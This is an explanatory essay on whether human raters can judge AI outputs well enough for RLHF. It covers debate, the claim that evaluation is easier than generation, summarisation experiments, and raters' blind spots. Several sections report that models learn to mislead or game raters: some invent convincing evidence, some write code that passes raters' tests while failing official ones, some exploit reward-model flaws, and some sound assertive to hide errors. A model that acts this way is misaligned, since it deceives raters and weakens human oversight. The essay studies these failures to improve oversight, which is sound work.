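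They therefore recommended starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know. In one informal trial, two people who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a judge who couldn't see it. The honest debater usually won. In another, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. Both trials tested judgements of correctness, so they are weak evidence about whether debate would bring people closer to the holiday, or the transit system, they would want on reflection.

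### From NP to the smartphone you prefer

After moving to OpenAI, Jan Leike turned the assumption about "many tasks" into a general principle. In a December 2022 post, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he gave five reasons for optimism, one of which was that evaluation is easier than generation. He said this holds across many domains, including alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend).

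In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) illustrated the principle first with NP and then with sports, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well themselves. He added that it is much easier to work out which smartphone you prefer than to build one.

A spectator who says the wrong team is winning has made a mistake that the score will show, but a shopper who prefers the blue phone hasn't made a mistake. The shopper could be wrong about the phone's battery life or security, but Leike's example is only about which phone the shopper prefers. Shoppers can easily say which phone they prefer, but this is no reason to think they are good at finding security flaws.

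In the same talk, Leike named cryptography as an exception, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. He thought the important question was whether the principle holds for alignment research, and he argued that it does. If new ideas were as hard to evaluate as to invent, researchers would struggle to share their discoveries, because their colleagues would have to reinvent them. This is a sensible point about correctness, and it fits the way science normally works. It is less reassuring about research from a system whose training rewards whatever reviewers approve. Leike himself raised the objection that such a system would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but contain a fundamental flaw.

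He wanted machines to do all the cognitive work of evaluation so that people could concentrate on expressing their preferences. He added that preferences are hard to express in a complex setting because a person has to understand what is going on. This clearly separates the two kinds of judgement, since machines find the facts and people decide what they want. A person can therefore state a preference sincerely and still choose badly if the machines' account of the facts is wrong.

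A year later, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) treated both kinds of judgement as a single problem, that of choosing between two labels when the truth is "out there somewhere" but usually unavailable. Leike's examples included "is the statement true?" and "which assistance response is better?", and he allowed that such questions might not have one crisp, correct answer. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on who reads it, but there may be no hidden truth about which of two equally accurate replies is better until someone says whose judgement counts.

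Leike also reported an experiment in which a large model was trained on labels from a smaller one. The large model outperformed the smaller model on a range of standard language tasks, but barely did so on reward modelling, which means predicting which response raters would choose. He took this as some evidence that RLHF will stop working well once models become more capable than their raters, although people differ from small models in many ways. The experiment was not designed to separate taste from other differences between the tasks, so taste may have played no part in the poor result.

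### Liking and expecting

Christiano described the basic strategy in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a retrospective on his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020. He wrote that the simplest plausible approach is for people to evaluate an AI's actions by "how much we expect to like their consequences", and then to train the AI to take the actions they rate highly. He said he had held this view since 2015.

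"Like" refers to a preference and "expect" to a forecast. One can write the two parts as

rating of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × how much the person would like it),

where Σ means adding up over all the possible outcomes. This is the same kind of sum as the one for a rater who watches the robot hand and is unsure whether it has grasped the object, except that the uncertainty is now about the future.

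Suppose the traveller rates a trip to Bali 10 points, a trip to Alaska 6 and a holiday stuck at home 0. Alaska needs no passport, so its expected score is 6. Bali's expected score depends on the chance of getting a passport. It is 10 if the passport is certain, 9 with an expedited service that works 90% of the time, and 2 if the chance is 20%. The traveller's preferences are the same in every case, and Bali is the better choice whenever the chance is above 60%. A traveller who mistakes a 20% chance for a certainty therefore picks the wrong holiday even though they are right about what they enjoy.

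Christiano's first concern about the strategy was that "Evaluating consequences is hard." His second was that an AI system might behave well until it can do serious harm, perhaps too quickly for anyone to correct it. Both are problems with the forecast. He knew of them when he worked on RLHF, and said he did that work partly to encourage research on better methods.

He also recalled considering feedback from an algorithm for the 2017 experiments, until Amodei, his manager, convinced him that human feedback would be more compelling. He wanted to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of expensive feedback, and he could have shown that without collecting any human preferences.

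If the safety argument relied only on correctness judgements, that would explain why the researchers compared evaluation to NP problems and used a judge who answers "true" or "false". But this reading would leave out the user's intentions and Christiano's word "like", since a paper can be free of errors and still answer a question that nobody wanted answered.

If the argument relied only on preference judgements, the user's authority would make sense, but there would be no reason for the researchers to devote much of their work to assistants and debates that help people find hidden flaws. A person whose verdict sets the standard cannot approve a wrong answer, so they would not need that help.

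The best-fitting reading is that people's preferences set the goal and factual forecasts indicate whether an action will achieve it. This matches Christiano's sentence, the passport in the holiday example and Leike's plan for machines to do the cognitive labour. It is still an interpretation, because the researchers did not consistently separate the two kinds of judgement. It also needs some adjustment for a finished novel, where the reader already has the result and little to forecast, and for people who would change their minds about what they like after reflection.

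### Two ways for judging to be easy

On this reading, the claim that evaluation is easier than production has to cover the forecast as well as the preference. Picking a favourite is easy because the judge sets the standard, but that doesn't make a forecast easier to check. Anyone who uses the smartphone example to show that evaluation is easy, and then concludes that people can evaluate alignment research, has changed the meaning of "evaluation".

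Even where there are facts to check, evaluation can be easier than production and still be unreliable. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 research papers, of which 100 are sound. A reviewer approves all the sound papers and rejects 95% of the unsound ones. This takes much less work than writing the papers, and about 95% of the verdicts are right. But the reviewer also approves 495 of the 9,900 unsound papers, so about 83% of the 595 approved papers are unsound.

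Now suppose a reader goes through 10,000 short stories and likes 595. It would make no sense to say the reader was wrong to like 495 of them. Some might disappoint on a second reading, but there is no separate list of truly enjoyable stories to check the reader's choices against.

The researchers were aware of this problem. Leike and colleagues limited their assumption to "many tasks" and called the exploitation of flaws in a reward model possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. Christiano said that evaluation is hard. The change of meaning is a risk mainly when the principle is stated in general terms, because examples about taste can then be used to support a claim about finding errors.

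### Programs that halt

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the use of NP because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the theory shows that verification is easier than generation only among problems where verification is already easy.

His counterexample was a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but verification is impossible in general because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

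Christiano replied that a person who asks for a halting program doesn't have to accept every program that meets the description. If it isn't obvious that the program halts, they can ask for a simpler one. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile barely over six inches is difficult to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary who is looking for ways to fool the customer, because a program could seem obviously fine and still contain a trick. Christiano agreed that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but said it is quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, since someone who claims to have found a way to break in can prove it by breaking in. He had looked at entries in a contest for deceptive programs and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly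 quickly after someone pointed it out.

Wentworth doubted that this was good evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the cases they could not verify. Christiano thought one could still test the matter by looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, in areas where the truth eventually comes out.

Both were discussing correctness, since whether a program halts does not depend on anyone's preferences. Christiano's reply is a good case for using AI systems to find flaws, because it separates the hard work of finding a flaw from the easier work of confirming it. But confirming the reported flaws does not show that there are no others, so the person still depends on the system to find and report every flaw that matters.

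### Choosing a refrigerator

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guessed that Christiano considers verification generally easy and explained why he himself does not. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expected research delegated to AI systems to have unseen flaws for the same reason.

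One of his examples was a desk and screen that gradually give their user a sore neck. The user always preferred not to have one, but was mistaken about what the furniture would do. This is the same kind of error as choosing Bali without knowing about the passport.

Wentworth wanted the refrigerator that was best by his own long-term values, but he said that neither his stated values nor his choices were a perfect guide to them. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. So a person may be unsure whether they would like an outcome, as well as whether it will happen. Irving and Askell hoped to solve the first difficulty by appealing to reflection.

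Wentworth concluded that choosing a refrigerator is not an NP problem. A commenter objected that it isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense at all, because nobody has stated it as a task for a computer. If the buyer had an efficient function for scoring refrigerators, they could score every model in the shop and pick the highest, so finding the best one would be easy too. Without such a function, complexity theory doesn't apply to the choice. By the same reasoning, it can't support the claim that smartphones are easier to evaluate than to build, even though that claim is obviously true.

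Another commenter replied that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is *easy*, when the actual claim was that it is *easier* than generation. On this view, a refrigerator's hidden defects matter only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. That is a fair defence of Assumption 2 as Leike and colleagues worded it, but it makes the assumption less useful for safety, since judging can be easier than producing and still let through a serious error. When a different critic accused Wentworth of assuming that most important properties are hard to verify, he replied that one such property could be enough. If survival depends on an AI system having a property that people can't verify, they can't safely leave the work to AI. He gave strategic deception as a possible case.

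Some readers also objected that Wentworth had misrepresented Christiano. One said Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy, and thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Christiano's 2023 post supports the objection, since it lists the difficulty of evaluating consequences as the first problem with the strategy. Wentworth had presented his account of Christiano's view as a best guess, so the mistake does little to weaken his own argument about hidden defects. But it means the two probably disagreed less about whether evaluation is hard than about whether people with AI assistance could do it well enough.

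### Leike's position in January 2026

By January 2026, Leike was working at Anthropic and was more optimistic than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that the newest models misbehaved much less in automated tests than models from earlier in 2025. But he said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced. Once models took actions that people could not understand, many current methods would no longer work the same way. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it remained unsolved.

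He also reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's research had focused for much of 2025 on helping people evaluate AI on them. The team did not know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from careful reasoning. He wrote that alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, partly because it requires research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing), which his team did not know how to evaluate reliably.

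Leike no longer relied mainly on the general principle that evaluation is easier than production. He pointed to areas of alignment research where his team could measure progress, and suggested that AI systems could make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. He also argued that people need only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He expected to understand what such a system was doing because alignment research is his team's field.

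Researchers can expose a false result by repeating an experiment, but repeating it doesn't show whether the question was worth asking. Reviewers who read a system's work can still miss its mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure would concentrate the mistakes of an AI doing research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Systems that share training data might also make the same mistakes, so having one check another could help less than expected.

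Researchers at Anthropic faced a related difficulty in 2026 when they tested how well models judge research proposals. They had to use human judgement as the standard, but people often disagreed, so they concentrated on cases where people agreed, which gave them a clear answer to score the models against. But if a good proposal is one that will lead to a discovery, the people who agreed could all still be wrong.

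## Summaries: one label for accuracy and style

In 2019, OpenAI researchers began using RLHF to train language models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. A summary has to be both accurate and well written, and this was the first such mixed task on which developers tried RLHF at scale. Raters gave a single verdict that covered both accuracy and style.

### Models that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed raters four outputs at a time from GPT-2, an early language model, and asked them to pick the best. Training on their choices worked well when the question was only about style. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's "positive and happy" story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

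For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 labels, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. They did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, but they skipped greetings and other preamble.

The researchers told raters to mark down any summary containing information that wasn't in the source, but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries themselves, they found that 26 and 29 were accurate. For a model trained on human-written examples, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names.

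But raters also preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The researchers admitted that the raters had used a different standard from the one they wanted the model to learn.

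They also saw a problem with asking raters to pick one summary. A rater may know which summary is accurate, which is grammatical and which covers the important points, but still has to weigh these qualities against one another. The researchers found this hard too. When choosing among four summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the raters less than half the time. They doubted that averaging more labels would solve the problem, and suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it.

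### Teaching raters the researchers' standard

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to remove the mismatch by training the raters more closely. They defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, the raters were extending the designers' judgement, so a rater could be wrong even about style if the researchers would have chosen differently.

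New raters practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the raters who performed worst. Raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.

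The instructions listed six qualities, generally in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one off against another, and told raters they would learn this through practice. So raters knew accuracy mattered, but not how much clarity would make up for a false statement.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the raters had apparently learned to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. These figures don't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from mistakes and how much from differences in taste. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but discussion can increase agreement either by revealing mistakes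 or by bringing people's tastes closer together.

Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time on every pair, the majority would have matched them about 81% of the time:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81.

The smaller gain suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. They may have overlooked the same errors, shared preferences that the researchers didn't have, or found some pairs harder than others.

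Stiennon and colleagues also looked again at why raters preferred the opening of a news article to its human-written summary. In the 20 cases of strong preference they examined, 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were probably highlights from news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' choices were reasonable. Some preferences that looked odd in 2019 may therefore have been correct judgements that the human-written summary was faulty.

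### Four scores for one summary

To compare the finished models, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to give each summary four separate scores from 1 to 7, for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. A summary with any information that wasn't in the post, however minor, could score no more than 5 for accuracy. The models trained on human feedback scored higher than those trained only on human-written examples on all four measures, most clearly on coverage.

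A reader who sees only overall scores can't tell when the higher-rated summary is the less accurate one. In one post, a young man asks whether the girl he has been seeing thinks of him as her boyfriend. His own summary, which says their feelings were "obviously mutual", scored 4 for accuracy and 6 overall. The post's title, used as a summary, scored 7 for accuracy but 2 overall, because it left out most of the story.

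The researchers used these scores to evaluate the models but trained the reward model on overall comparisons, so it had to learn from many pairs how much raters cared about accuracy. It did learn something about accuracy. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. An overall label can convey a factual difference well when the two summaries differ in little else.

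### When the reward model was wrong about the raters

Training hard against a reward model can produce summaries that the raters themselves dislike. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the system moved away from its starting point:

total reward = r − β × log(p/p₀).

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the system in training writes the summary, and p₀ is the probability that the starting system writes it. β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the value in the main experiments, a summary that has become a million times more likely loses about 0.7 points.

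The researchers varied the penalty using an earlier reward model. With light training, raters liked the summaries better. With more training, the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. One summary described a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and ended by begging for help. Nearly all of this system's summaries had the same form, though they kept the rough gist of each post.

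Raters had approved of the copying in 2019, but here they disliked the summaries, and the reward model had predicted their choices wrongly. Better rater training might not have prevented this failure, since the raters could already see that the summaries were bad.

### A false date and a dull summary

Stiennon and colleagues published one comparison, chosen from ten on which raters disagreed, to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage. In the post being summarized, a woman worried that shopping for a wedding dress would make her cry about her absent mother. One summary wrongly said she was having doubts about trying on dresses, but also mentioned her worries about the bridal party. The other was entirely accurate but missed the point of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

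A simplified case shows why such a vote is hard to interpret. Summary A contains one false date but reads well, so it scores 5 out of 7 for accuracy and 7 for style. Summary B is accurate but dull, scoring 7 for accuracy and 4 for style. If a rater gives accuracy a weight of w and style a weight of 1 − w, then A's lead over B is

[5w + 7(1 − w)] − [7w + 4(1 − w)] = 3 − 5w.

Ana and Ben both know that the date is false. Ana weighs accuracy and style equally (w = 0.5), so A leads by 0.5 and she picks A. Ben gives accuracy a weight of 0.8, so A trails by 1 and he picks B. Neither has made a factual mistake. Their labels cancel out, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair alone would give both summaries the same score.

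Now suppose Carla cares about accuracy as much as Ben does but doesn't notice the false date. She gives A full marks for accuracy, so it leads by 0.6 and she picks it, producing the same label as Ana. Showing Carla the correct date would correct her error and change her choice. It wouldn't change Ana's, because she already knows the date is wrong. A developer could still overrule Ana by deciding that summaries must be accurate before style counts at all, but that would be a decision about what summaries should be like. A developer can't tell from the label "A beat B" alone whether to correct an error or make that kind of decision.

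### Critiques written by a model

If raters like Carla miss errors, an AI system could point them out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models on human-written critiques of summaries, then tested whether the models' own critiques helped raters find flaws.

Each task asked for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The researchers used three kinds of summary. A model wrote the first, a person wrote the second honestly, and the same person wrote the third with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. For each kind, one rater worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model. The raters had to list as many problems as they could find.

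Raters with help found about 50% more problems. On summaries written by the model, raters working alone found a problem 54% of the time and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found a problem 78% of the time and the average fell to 4.9.

Those figures alone don't rule out that the critiques led raters to make trivial or false complaints. The planted flaws allowed a check, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged the other complaints, and about the same share were valid with help (71%) as without (73%). This is good evidence that the critiques helped reveal real problems, although even with help raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

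The evidence is weaker for the kind of label RLHF usually needs. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave critiques to raters who were comparing two summaries, and measured the raters' accuracy against the combined verdict of five people working without help. Human-written critiques improved accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. This verdict was an uncertain standard, since all five could miss the same flaw or share the same taste.

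### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to produce an answer, judge it and criticise it. They had the model write two answers and select one, either by estimating how likely each was to contain a flaw or by writing a critique of each. In the second method, a person (or, on artificial tasks, a program) assessed how serious each critique was. They then measured how often the selected answer beat an ordinary one. Choosing at random would score 50%. Choosing perfectly between two would score 75%, because half the time the selected answer would be the ordinary one, and that counts as half a win.

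Selecting outputs by the model's own judgement or by its critiques generally beat choosing at random, so the models could judge and criticise somewhat better than they could write. For summaries, the model's judgement worked better than its critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Critiques worked better for addition problems, where a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one, and a program can confirm it at once.

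The researchers took the gap for summaries as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't put into words. That would matter for safety, because a rater can't act on a flaw that the model detects but doesn't explain. But this is hard to establish from the summaries, because human ratings were the standard. A model might have learned what kind of writing raters like without detecting any specific error.

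### Criticising someone's taste

The model's critiques of one summary of a coronavirus article covered both fact and taste. In one, the model pointed out that the article did not describe a Navy ship moving people away from infection hotspots, which a rater could check by reading the article. In others, it criticized details as irrelevant. The rater agreed about the last sentence but not about the ship. Rereading the article would not settle this disagreement, because relevance depends on what the reader wanted to know.

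A critique of fact can show Carla that the date is false. A critique of taste might help Ana notice that summary A is wordy. She can then decide whether she minds, and her choice may come closer to her considered preference. If she doesn't mind, the critique hasn't changed her view, but she hasn't refuted it either. She also risks adopting the critic's taste simply because the critique sounds authoritative.

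Saunders and colleagues recognised that critiques might not make sense as a training signal for more subjective tasks. If raters want different things, every summary may draw criticism from someone. They also suggested that raters could pick out the critiques they care about from a long list, which could help developers adapt a model to each rater's preferences. The choices would give developers some information about how much a rater values different qualities, which an overall comparison leaves out.

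Testing such help would be harder. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended the planted-flaw method as a general way to measure whether an assistant helps people evaluate AI. The experimenter makes an answer worse and checks whether the evaluator can find the flaw. The experimenter knows that a false date makes an answer worse, but would have to decide whose taste to go by before saying the same of a longer sentence or a sadder ending.

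### Separating the questions

One way to isolate accuracy is to keep style nearly constant. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of similar factual answers from the same model and changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. Three human raters then compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties and preferred the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time in the rest, or in only about 63% of all ratings. Since the answers were so alike, most of the other ratings probably reflect missed errors rather than a preference for the altered answer's style.

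Another way is to ask about each quality separately. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, including the summaries from 2020. It had 21 AI models choose the better answer in each pair and, in separate questions, compare the two on 87 qualities such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. The original labels recorded human or AI preferences in eleven of the datasets and followed a benchmark's own criteria in the other six.

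The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to each quality, using the formula

P(picks A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))).

Each d records which answer the model rates higher on a given quality, each w is the weight of that quality, and b is a constant. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but it splits the score difference into parts.

Many of the models disagreed in the way Ana and Ben did. The researchers left out two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. Among the other 19, even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. Given two home-workout plans, for example, all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 on which was better. Seven human raters showed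 a similar pattern on 21 cases, agreeing on 92.8% of the individual qualities but only 57.6% of the overall choices. The researchers had selected those cases, so the results show that people can disagree in this way, but not how often.

The models' agreement was high on average across 87 qualities, but much lower on factual accuracy. When models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64.2% of the time. In each of the other cases, if one answer really was more accurate, at least one model was mistaken, as Carla was.

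Cao and colleagues also changed the weights to match the labels in each dataset, without changing the models' judgements of the individual qualities. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. A developer could use this method to make a judge like Ana put accuracy first. It would not help a judge like Carla, who already gives accuracy a high weight but hasn't noticed that the date is false.

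## Reading questions and code: raters who approve wrong answers

A reading-comprehension question or a programming exercise has a right answer, so researchers can count how often raters accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). They couldn't count mistakes when seven raters split over a summary, because that choice was partly a matter of taste. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) counted false positives before and after training and found that RLHF made them more common.

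### More approval, no more accuracy

In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

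For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts, so a rater who approved a wrong answer because it was well written earned less.

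The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments in this same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Passing the two simplest tests correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

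In all three cases, raters approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
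| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The error rate counts both wrong answers that raters approved and right answers that they rejected. In the first row it ends at 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

Raters found the trained model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote while failing most of the official ones. Reduced effort does not explain the rise in errors, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The rise was also not limited to a few gullible raters, since the error rate increased for between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the case.

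Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was right. Accuracy improved, and raters mistook the remaining wrong answers for right ones far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Three minutes and a missing story

A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, which takes most adults about 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues took their time limits from earlier studies and pointed out that people who rate chatbots online may spend only a minute. The limits are therefore realistic for a lot of rating data, but we can't tell from the results how often an expert with several hours would be fooled.

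The experiment was also small. The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of the time. With only ten raters judging code, the rise in their error rate barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The evidence from the reading task is stronger (p = 0.003).

The most serious objection is that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

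Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena data, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper had not mentioned this.

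Chandna and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat Wen and colleagues' figures as typical of RLHF. But the raters did have the story and still approved more wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that their false positives were an illusion. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained the model in only one of the three cases. In the programming task they found a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the exercises cut short. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly ordinary training brings it out.

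*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language measured in the study also became more common. This is weaker evidence that raters believed the misleading answers, because they were rating satisfaction rather than accuracy.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

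A confident tone alone can make an answer's errors harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

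Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of outputs generated with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. For cautious outputs the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%, and for assertive outputs 2.2% and 24.6%. So the assertive outputs contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have judged the assertive version the most accurate when it was the least accurate.

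The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not a perfect standard. Besides differing in tone, the cautious outputs tended to be shorter than the assertive ones, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers missed so many of the errors in the assertive ones.

Raters' general opinion of an answer also affected their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly called them irrelevant and also marked them as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be true. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of the whole answer and then let it guide how they judge each part.

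A separate group scored overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than a refusal to answer did. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, though good answers may strike people as more assertive. A model trained on such scores may learn to sound certain whether or not it is right.

### Jargon, length and vagueness

A reward model can also overvalue features that the raters don't like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features, and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people.

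The reward models picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For answers with added jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. People were slightly less likely to prefer answers with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model was clearly more likely to prefer them (+0.36).

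The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A slight preference like this might arise because experts use jargon and also tend to give better answers, but a reward model can learn to favour the jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as the worse one. The rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell to 32.5% overall. When the feature was agreement with the user, the rate rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

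The study used people's preferences as its standard and did not check whether those people had noticed factual errors. Removing all these conflicts would therefore not address mistakes that raters overlook. Vagueness contributes to both problems. The reward models favored it more than people did, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may not have penalized it in the training data because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

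*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all five reward models it tested still favoured agreement with the user, but that the four newer ones did so much less than the older one.

### A vote of 101 raters

Adding raters helps a majority vote catch an error if each rater is more likely than not to spot it. If each is more likely to miss it, adding raters makes the majority more likely to miss it too.

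Suppose an answer contains a persuasive error that each rater has a 40% chance of spotting, and that the raters judge independently. One rater is right 40% of the time. A majority of three is right if at least two spot the error, which has a probability of

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352.

With 11 raters, the majority is right about 25% of the time. With 101 raters, an average of 40.4 will spot the error, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. A correct majority needs at least 51, which is more than two standard deviations above the average, so it happens about 2% of the time. If each rater had a 60% chance of spotting the error instead of 40%, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described both cases in 1785.

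The raters in this example make the same mistake without copying one another, because the same answer is hard for all of them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, lists gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases as reasons raters are unreliable. People hired for the same job often have these in common.

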